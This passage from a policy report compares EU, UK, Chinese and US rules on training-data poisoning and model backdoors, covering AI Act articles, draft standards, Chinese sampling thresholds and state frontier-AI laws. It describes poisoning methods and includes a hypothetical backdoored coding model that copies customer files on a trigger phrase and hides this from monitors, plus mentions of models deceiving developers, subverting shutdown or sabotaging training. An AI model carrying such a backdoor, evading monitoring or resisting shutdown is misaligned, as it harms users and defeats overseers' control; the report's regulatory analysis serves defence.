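| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Data governance, including the data's origin | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 53, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation of provenance and curation, and a public summary | August 2025 |
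| Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025 |

Under Article 53, the developer must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. Annex XI says the documentation must include the type and provenance of the training data, how the developer obtained, selected, and cleaned or filtered it, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources. Companies that build on the model get a shorter document, which also covers the data's type and provenance.

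This is more than most American buyers can demand, but the documentation does not have to show that the data is unaltered. "Public web crawl, January to June 2025, filtered for spam and duplicates" could truthfully describe a poisoned corpus. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to produce either document unless the model poses systemic risk, so the firm in Lyon may get no documentation for the model it downloaded.

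Every developer, including those of open models, has to publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template for this summary requires large developers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. The summary was not meant as a security measure and wouldn't work as one, because a small, expired website would not make the list.

Of these provisions, only Article 55 imposes security duties on a foundation-model developer, and it doesn't mention training data. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, suggests securing datasets along with model weights, algorithms and servers. That would cover an intruder who replaces files on the developer's servers. It is much less clear that a model has inadequate cybersecurity if its developer downloads a poisoned page from the open web, because that involves no break-in.

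So the Act's explicit rule on poisoning applies to the company that sells the loan-scoring system, while the company that collected the trillions of tokens has only a general cybersecurity duty, and only if its model is large enough.

### The dates and the fines in December 2026

The Act's high-risk rules were supposed to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a regulation of 8 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744. According to the National Law Review, the regulation took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline.

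The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

This postponement did not cover the chapter on general-purpose models, whose duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaking them since 2 August 2026.

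A provider that breaches Article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the limit is whichever is higher, so a company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €3 billion. The same limit applies to developers of general-purpose models. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools, gives the same maximum for Article 15 breaches but still shows the old August 2026 deadline.

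### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Because Article 55 is so general, the Commission had experts write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show how they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

The chapter's security commitment covers unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, and most of the detailed measures protect the model's weights. For example, signatories must encrypt unreleased weights and limit who can access them. This makes sense for the threat the drafters had in mind, because a thief who copies the weights of a dangerous model gets its capabilities without its safeguards.

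An appendix lists measures that signatories are to take against insider threats, including checking training data for signs of tampering, running background checks on staff, and using sandboxes that stop a model from sabotaging its own training environment. The chapter sets no method, frequency or threshold for checking the data, and it lets signatories substitute other measures that achieve the same objective.

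This is still a real step beyond Article 55, because it names the problem and makes the developer, who has the data, responsible for it. Its place among the insider threats is a little odd, though, because outsiders carry out split-view and frontrunning poisoning. A developer that took the heading literally could check changes made by its own staff and ignore the data it had downloaded.

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and find its own way to show that it does.

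A signatory also has to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risks and describe that allocation in its safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In principle, the AI Office could therefore ask who owns the risk of sabotage and what that person has done about the data.

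*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November 2026 in which several organisations and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The summary's examples are computing power and evaluation results, but the complaint applies at least as well to training data, which is far harder for an outsider to inspect. Also in November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their security practices after recent safety incidents.

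### How a harmonised standard makes a duty testable

The EU expects vague duties like the one in Article 15(5) to become concrete through harmonised standards. These are technical documents that private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For AI the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. The process goes roughly like this:

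1. The Commission sends a request that identifies the legal requirements to be covered.
2. A joint committee of experts, JTC 21, writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies collect comments in a public "enquiry", which a formal vote normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission compares it with the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

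The reference gives the standard its legal effect. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. Providers may instead prove compliance in some other way, but most will probably prefer the presumption.

If the loan-scoring firm had trained its model on 200,000 old loan files, it could argue under Article 15(5) alone that restricting access to them was an appropriate measure. A regulator might think the firm should also have checked the files for changes, and a court would have to decide. The firm's position would be different if, to take an invented example, a harmonised standard required providers to verify a hash of every training file before each run and keep the results. The regulator could then ask for the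 logs of the last 12 runs. If the firm had only nine, it would lose its presumption of conformity and have to explain the missing logs.

How far this works depends on how the experts write the standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires CEN and CENELEC to cover everything in Article 15(5) and to include, "where applicable", testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". Each standard must also have an annex that shows providers which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

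But the Commission allows specifications that describe a process instead of a result. It also defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. This is a serious limitation for poisoning, because NIST's taxonomy lists a weakness for nearly every defence, and the stronger defences are often the least mature. The experts could easily end up with a standard that tests whether a provider has a procedure for finding poisoned data, but not whether the procedure finds any.

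Developers of general-purpose models have no standard they can follow to gain a presumption of conformity. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice, which does not bring a presumption of conformity.

### prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". It went out for enquiry in May 2026, and DIN, Germany's national standards body, took comments until 15 July (DIN, 2026).

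CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) follows the wording of the Act closely. Its clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning each have the same five parts (Prevent, Detect, Respond, Resolve and Control), which are the five verbs of Article 15(5). A later chapter on testing includes clauses on "poisoning resistance testing" and acceptance criteria. The provider also has to document the threats it identified, the measures it took and the tests it ran.

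Some of the draft's definitions are useful. It defines "control", which the Act leaves vague, as limiting the consequences of an attack over time, for instance by keeping it from spreading. This is close to NIST's advice to design an application so that a poisoned model can do little harm. The draft's definition of data poisoning is wider than the usual one because it includes data that a finished model looks up while answering. Planting a false document in a company's search index would count, although no training takes place. However, the draft defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, so it does not distinguish unaltered data from correct data.

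CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough, which Article 15(5) lacks. The introduction acknowledges, however, that providers cannot eliminate these risks. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", it lets them use another measure as long as they justify the choice in their technical documentation. This is less strict than a fixed rule but stricter than the "where feasible" wording in the cyber agencies' joint guidance, because the provider must record its reasons where an assessor can read them.

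Like NIST's taxonomy, the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other documents. It also leaves data governance to a separate standard. Article 10 will have its own standard, prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development in July. A provider will need to read at least the draft and prEN 18284 together.

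Both drafts are late. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. When the enquiry opened, CEN-CENELEC's catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the publication date for *prEN 18282*. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves little time for further delay unless the Commission extends it again.

So far, only one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been both published and referenced in the Official Journal. The Luxembourg list shows that it was published in July 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the Official Journal reference on 19 October. If prEN 18282 were published in January 2027 and its reference took about as long to follow, providers would have it in the spring, with more than half a year to prepare. That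 would be tolerable, but these standards have missed every deadline so far.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. They will address comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18282 took this route and an expert pointed out in June 2026 that its poisoning test misses backdoors, the first edition could still be published with that flaw and carry a presumption of conformity.

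Outsiders also have trouble following the work. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies write AI standards. The final texts should be easier to get, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards.

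### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The United Kingdom is outside the EU, so the AI Act binds British companies only when they do business in the EU. The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, four months before its cyber agency signed the joint guidance on data security. Under each of the code's 13 principles, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. This distinction matters only to organisations that claim to follow the code.

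ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. The substance is largely the same.

The code warns that public data from the web might be poisoned and that developers will probably discover this after training, "if at all". Its main requirement is therefore that developers "shall document how they obtained the public training data, where it came from" and how they use it in the model. At a minimum, the record covers the source, such as the address of the scraped page, and the date and time of the download.

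That record would help a developer find training data that turns out to have been tampered with. Suppose researchers announce in May that an attacker bought a domain the previous September and replaced the pictures on it. A developer that recorded the web address and download time of every item could search for the domain, find the pictures it downloaded in November, remove them and consider retraining. A developer that recorded only "web images, 2025" could not tell whether it had downloaded any of the replaced pictures. For Wikipedia, the date of the snapshot would let the developer compare a suspicious article with the site's public edit history.

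An auditor could test compliance without any further standard by picking 50 items from the training set and asking for the address and time of each, which is simpler than checking any requirement in Article 15(5).

The code's other provisions on data are less exact. Developers must protect training data against unauthorised access. They must also check and sanitise data when they design a model and when they revise it in response to user feedback, but the code doesn't specify a method or a threshold for discarding suspect data. It requires cryptographic hashes for model components that developers release to others. The minimum record for training data doesn't include a hash, so it would not reveal later changes to the stored copy.

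Article 15(5) is broader than the UK's record-keeping rule, which is about public data and mostly helps a developer recover from a successful attack. Article 15(5) applies to private data, such as the loan files, and covers prevention, detection and response. Breaching it will also carry fines, whereas the UK rule is not legally binding.

In its request, the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate", especially on cybersecurity, so the experts could still copy ETSI's address-and-time rule into prEN 18282. Providers of high-risk systems would then have a precise rule with legal weight. But most of them don't scrape the web themselves. The companies that do are mainly foundation-model developers, and prEN 18282 would bind them only if they also sold a high-risk system.

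## Does China set numerical limits for training data?

China has had numerical limits for training data since 2024, while European experts are still drafting the standard that should make Article 15(5) testable. Under Chinese national standards, a developer must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, and must test the rest by sampling. But these limits apply to content the government objects to, such as incitement to subversion. The standards set no numerical limit on poisoned data, which they cover only in one recommendation and one loosely worded duty to look for backdoors.

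### From the 2023 measures to the 2025 standards

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government agencies issued in July 2023. Article 7 requires providers to use data from lawful sources and to take "effective measures" to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The article contains no numerical limits and doesn't mention tampering. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that only uses a model internally.

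China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published numerical limits in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). On 25 April 2025 the government issued two national standards that kept these figures, and both took effect on 1 November 2025.

GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), covers the whole service, from training data to the complaints channel. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it. GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers data in more detail.

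### The numbers

The developer samples each source before collecting from it, and may not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is prohibited. It samples the data again after collection, and may not train on data from that source if the prohibited share is above the same limit. The developer then filters all the data. Finally, people check a random sample of the whole collection by hand, and software checks a much larger sample.

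| Test | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45652 (2025) | GB/T 45654 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a source if prohibited content exceeds | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Items checked by hand | At least 4,000 | At least 4,000 | At least 4,000 for each type of data |
| Share that must be clean | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Data checked by software | At least 10% | At least 10% | At least 10% of each type |
| Share that must be clean | 98% | 98% | 98% |

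In a sample of 4,000 items, up to 160 may contain prohibited content. The sample is big enough for its purpose, because a collection with 5% prohibited content would nearly always fail and one with 3% would nearly always pass, however large the collection is. One person spending a minute on each item could check the sample in less than two working weeks.

The 5% rule is less strict than it appears because neither standard sets a sample size for checking a source. A developer could look at 20 pages of a website, find one bad page and accept the site. GB/T 45654 also defines a source broadly, as a domain name, a data provider, an open-source dataset "or the like". A developer could therefore treat a public web crawl as a single dataset and check it once, instead of counting each domain as a source and sampling every site.

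GB/T 45652 isn't entirely consistent either. Besides the 4,000-item test, it has assessors draw at least 1,000 items from the filtered data, and the developer must have recorded any prohibited content among them and kept it out of training. If both tests are applied literally, a developer whose training data is 2% prohibited content would pass the 4,000-item test but fail the 1,000-item one.

The same standard requires each type of data, such as images or text in one language, to come from at least two sources, each supplying at least 1% of it. If every website counted as a source, no type of data could come from more than 100 websites. That would rule out ordinary web crawls, so the drafters probably meant broad kinds of source, such as websites, outside organisations and users. The standard sets no number for foreign data, requiring only that it be combined with a "reasonable" proportion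 of domestic data.

### What counts as prohibited content

An appendix to GB/T 45654 divides "illegal and unhealthy information", the official term, into 29 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy.

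One of the 29 is "false and harmful information", which would cover some poisoned data. If an attacker planted articles claiming that a vaccine causes blindness, a reviewer should mark them as failures. But most attacks in NIST's taxonomy don't need prohibited content. If someone bought a lapsed domain and replaced a picture of an apple with a company's logo, the logo would pass review. So would a page of harmless text containing an odd phrase that later works as a trigger.

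Even if reviewers could recognise poisoning, these percentage limits would be a poor fit for it, because an attacker may need very little data. *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a few hundred documents can be enough. A random sample of 4,000 items would probably miss them.

The Chinese word *anquan* in the standards' titles can mean either safety or security. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" for GB/T 45654 because the standard mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. CSET's overview *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) links the standards to the leadership's concern that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

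### Records of where data came from

The rules on records are more useful against tampering than the percentages. Under GB/T 45652, a developer must record the web address of each site it collects from, and each item's metadata must include the address of the item or its page. For data from another organisation, the developer keeps the dataset's name, the organisation's name and the contract or licence. It must also separate and label training batches so that it can trace the data later.

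Under GB/T 45654, assessors check this by picking at least 1,000 items that the developer collected itself and looking for records "such as timestamps and source information". Every item must have them. The British code has a similar rule on web addresses and download times, but no test for it.

The standard also requires a developer that downloads the content behind a list of web addresses, such as LAION-5B, to treat that content as data it collected itself. The developer therefore can't rely on the list's licence and must keep its own collection records. Like the British code's minimum record, these records don't have to include a hash.

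A developer may not use purchased data unless the seller can provide commitments and supporting material on the data's source, quality and safety. This rule is stricter than the allied agencies' advice to "strongly consider" asking for certification.

### The clauses on poisoning and backdoors

Clause 4(n) of GB/T 45652 recommends that providers test their data and repair or filter out any poisoned data. It describes two cases. In one, the attacker adds many mislabelled or irrelevant examples to make the model worse overall. In the other, the attacker adds examples with particular features so that the model gives wrong answers for particular inputs. These cases match NIST's availability and integrity attacks fairly well.

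However, the clause uses the word *yi* (should) instead of *ying* (shall), and the chapter on assessment makes the corresponding check optional, so a developer can skip it and still comply with the whole standard. The next clause is mandatory and requires an assessment of whether the data is truthful.

GB/T 45654 is firmer about backdoors. Under clause 5.1(c), developers "shall" regularly inspect the model for backdoors and promptly deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or by machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data. TC260-003 had no such clause. But GB/T 45654 sets no interval for these inspections, and the assessment only covers whether the developer has a technical plan and records of carrying it out. A developer could run a weak scan twice a year, find nothing and pass. Fine-tuning is also an unreliable remedy, because backdoors have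 survived it in research cited in NIST's taxonomy.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, asked for comments on further draft rules for AI that imitates human companions. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), the draft would require providers to clean and label their training data and to prevent poisoning and tampering.

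### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so neither text is binding by itself. They gain force through Article 17 of the 2023 measures, which requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. GB/T 45654 is intended mainly for these services and to support the filing process.

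TC260-003 required a provider filing a service to assess itself against every provision, or hire an outside firm to do so, and submit the report. If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and its legal part had to sign the report. A provider that built on another company's foundation model had to choose one that was already on file, which also put some pressure on the developers of those models.

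Failing a test did not automatically disqualify an application. If a company checked 4,000 items and found 3,800 (95%) clean, it would write "does not conform" for that provision and explain what it had done and how it planned to reach 96%. The overall conclusion would then be that the company "partially" met the requirements, and the document left the consequences to the authorities. A company could also use a different method if it showed that the method had the same effect.

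The 2025 version puts the sampling figures in an appendix marked "for reference", so they are formally weaker than the 5% rule, which is in the main text. In GB/T 45652, both are in the main text.

Under the 2023 measures, regulators can inspect a provider and require it to explain the sources and types of its training data. If no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The measures don't require anyone to publish the assessment reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a service has ever been held back over its training data. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter provisions of GB/T 45654 are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

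### The Ministry of State Security's warnings

On 5 August 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned on its WeChat account that polluted training data threatened national security. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the ministry cited research showing that training data containing 0.01% false text can increase harmful output by 11.2%. Vientiane Times' *China's Ministry of Public Security warns of cyber data pollution* adds that 0.001% can increase it by 7.2%, but attributes the warning to the wrong ministry. Science and Technology Daily (2025) also gives both figures.

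None of these reports names the research. It may be a medical experiment by Alber and colleagues, which the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises. They put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data, and harmful answers rose by 4.8% while the model's scores on standard tests stayed the same. The share of bad data matches the ministry's lower figure but the rise in harmful answers doesn't, so the connection is only a guess. If the guess is correct, the ministry turned a finding about medical answers into a claim about harmful output in general.

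The warning also mixes sabotage with ordinary bad data, such as false text generated by one model and used to train the next. The ministry's concern about 0.01% false text contrasts with the national standards, under which a collection can contain 4% prohibited content and still pass the manual check.

Zou also quotes Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, who wants China to make malicious data poisoning a crime and to assign liability when negligence contaminates data.

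The ministry's second warning, on 21 April 2026, was more clearly about attackers. Wang (2026), in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, describes a black market that floods websites with fake product reviews so that AI models pick them up in training or when searching the web for an answer. The ministry also warned that people plant backdoors by fine-tuning a model or adding a plug-in, so that the model recommends certain products when a keyword appears. It told AI operators to check their sources strictly and make the data traceable, both of which were already in the standards.

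Liu Yan, an expert at the Chinese security company Qi An Xin, doubts that routine tests can find such backdoors, so the inspections in GB/T 45654 may miss them. Guo reports in *国际合作必不可少,普通用户也有贡献,治理AI“投毒”需结合多方力量* that Liu proposes a national whitelist of datasets that people have reviewed and machines have cleaned. Only models trained on those datasets could run in critical infrastructure. This would be far stricter than a 5% limit but would also exclude most models trained on the open web.

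## What do frontier AI laws and policy proposals require?

China's standards recommend that developers test their training data for poisoning, but the American laws written specifically for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, don't even recommend this. California, New York and Illinois each require these companies to explain how they protect a model's weights, but not how they protect its training data. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data but only requires developers to describe it. Some federal bills and proposals go a little further. The clearest example is a think tank's proposal that every company selling AI to the government supply an AI bill of materials.

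### Three state laws from one template

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), signed that September, was the first US state law on frontier AI. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York and Illinois then copied most of it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Davis Wright Tremaine alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core regulatory template.

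Under that template, a large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. Only one of the ten topics the framework must cover is about protecting the model from tampering. All three laws require the developer to describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

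No duty in the three laws contains the words "training data", "poison", "provenance", "backdoor" or "tamper". The nearest phrase is "trained on a broad data set", in the definition of a foundation model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework due from 2028 |
| Framework must cover the security of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
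| Framework must cover the security of training data | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

New York's legislature first passed a broader bill that required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Under that version, a developer might have broken the law by releasing a model it knew had a dangerous backdoor. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repealed the earlier text and replaced it with California's approach, which has no such ban.

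Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including data stewardship, and found only "partial or vague alignment".

### Stealing a model and corrupting one

The clause on weights covers theft ("transfer"), in which somebody copies the weights, and sabotage ("modification"), in which an intruder changes them in the developer's storage. Ordinary security works fairly well against both because the developer knows which file is the right one. The developer can restrict access to the file, encrypt it, and compare its hash with the one recorded when training ended.

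An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need to alter the weights directly, because the developer's own authorised training run does it for them. As with the federal control SI-7, a hash of the finished weights would only confirm that nobody has altered the poisoned model after training.

A lawyer could argue that the clause covers an employee who slips false examples into a fine-tuning set, because this causes an unapproved change to the weights and the clause mentions internal parties. This broad reading is plausible for an insider or a break-in, but much less plausible for an attacker who buys an expired domain and waits for the developer to download the image they have substituted.

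The word "unreleased" narrows the clause further. That limit makes sense for theft, since a model that anyone may download can't be stolen. But a backdoor does at least as much harm after release, when other companies start building on the model.

The legislators' choice follows from the risks they had in mind. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Stolen weights fit this definition well because a thief can remove the safeguards from a dangerous model. It is harder to apply to a poisoned coding assistant that writes insecure code for a million programmers.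 The total damage might exceed $1 billion, but it would be spread over thousands of incidents, and a person would have asked for the code each time.

A legislature could close part of the gap by adding "and training data" after "model weights". Developers would then have to say how they protect the training data they store, but not what happened to a web page before they downloaded it.

### How a promise about data could become binding

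These laws could apply to training data indirectly. The first topic in every framework is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. NIST's secure development practices for AI include checking data for poisoning before training. A developer could adopt that practice in its framework, and all three states can fine a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework.

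A company that writes, "Before each training run, we verify the hash of every fine-tuning file," breaks the law if it skips a single check, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. If a competitor writes only, "We take appropriate steps to ensure the quality of our data," it could skip every check without clearly breaking the law. Developers therefore have a reason to be vague about data, and they can also leave it out altogether because it isn't on the list of required topics.

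New York's wording is slightly stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois ask only how they "approach" it. A company can withdraw a promise by changing its framework, but within 30 days it must publish the new version and justify any material change, so dropping a promised hash check would be visible.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the audit only assesses whether the company has complied with the Act's section on frameworks, so the auditor has no duty to examine training data unless the company's framework contains a promise about it.

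According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would also have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give a "nascent" auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement.

The laws also differ in how easily they could be extended to cover data. Each year, California's Department of Technology reviews only three of the law's definitions, all concerning who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model. The agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their laws, in reports that start in 2028 and 2029. The New York act's section on rulemaking authority might also let the state's new office add requirements without new legislation.

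### What happens when a developer finds a backdoor

A hypothetical case shows how little these laws require after a successful attack. An engineer at a large frontier developer discovers that a certain phrase makes the company's coding model copy a customer's files to an unknown server. She traces the behaviour to 400 web pages in the training data. As far as anyone knows, no customer has typed the phrase.

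The company probably doesn't have to report this to any of the three states. Unauthorised access to the weights, unauthorised changes to them, and loss of control each count as a "critical safety incident" only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that hasn't happened here. The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the backdoor also made the model hide the copying from the company's monitors, the company might have to report it.

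If the company releases a corrected model, it must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The report doesn't have to mention the 400 pages, even though other developers may well have downloaded them too.

An engineer who cleans data could speak up herself, but her legal protection is incomplete. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The term covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so she may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still applies to her.

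Hidden loyalties are a harder case. A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to secretly serve their interests, for example by giving subtly worse advice to a rival company or a foreign ministry. The behaviour may appear only after a trigger, which makes it a kind of backdoor. An outsider could try to plant it by poisoning the training data, in which case the laws apply about as weakly as they did to the 400 pages.

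The other possibility is that someone in charge of the developer plants it. An executive can have the authority to order the training run, so it is hard to call the resulting change to the weights "unauthorized". The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but only where these could be catastrophic. The whistleblower rules are probably the most useful part of the laws here. Large developers in California and Illinois must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Officers and directors normally see these reports every quarter, but one who is accused in a report does not see it.

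### Laws that ask what the data was

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the legislature's digest of SB 53, developers who make a generative AI system available to Californians must post "documentation regarding the data used by the developer to train" the system. They must do so for any system released since the start of 2022, and again after a substantial modification. The digest mentions no threshold for revenue or computing power, so AB 2013 applies to many companies that SB 53 does not cover.

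But AB 2013 only requires disclosure. A developer that trained an image model on LAION-400M could truthfully name the dataset without knowing that someone had replaced 1,000 of the pictures. Readers can learn from the documentation what kind of material went into a model. Like an AI bill of materials, it also helps somewhat after an attack becomes public, because customers can see which developers listed the affected dataset.

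A federal bill by Representative Madeleine Dean and Senator Peter Welch has a similar limit. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) says that it would create an administrative subpoena to help copyright owners learn which of their works a developer had used in training. As of August 2026, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced. It could still help developers respond to data poisoning. To answer such a subpoena accurately, a developer would have to be able to search its training data by source, which it would also need to do after learning that one of its sources was poisoned.

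The word "provenance" in a bill can mislead readers looking for rules on training data. In a 2026 budget bill from the New York State Assembly, "provenance data" means information attached to AI-generated content so that people can tell where a picture or video came from. The term does not cover records of a model's training data.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most drastic federal bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

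*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, says a new agency would "monitor frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle for dangerous capabilities". Those stages include training, but the summary doesn't mention training data, provenance or poisoning. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the draft would also give the head of the agency complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure. That presumably includes the servers that hold the training data, so the agency's inspectors could examine the data itself. It isn't clear that any American regulator can do that today.

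They may not look for poison, because the summary is about capabilities, meaning what a model is able to do. A backdoor usually changes when and for whom the model uses abilities it already has, rather than adding new ones. A test that measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack would give about the same result for a clean model and for one that attacks only when it sees a certain phrase. One of the summary's examples of a dangerous capability, subverting shutdown commands, is closer to a planted behaviour, but a test would reveal it only if the tester happened to trigger it.

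Cappelletti gave the bill (H.R. 10538) "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Its prospects improved somewhat when Democrats won the midterm elections in November, though Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support it. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Sanders also introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would slow the growth of computing capacity but would not protect the data that developers use to train models on existing capacity.

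### Proposals from outside government

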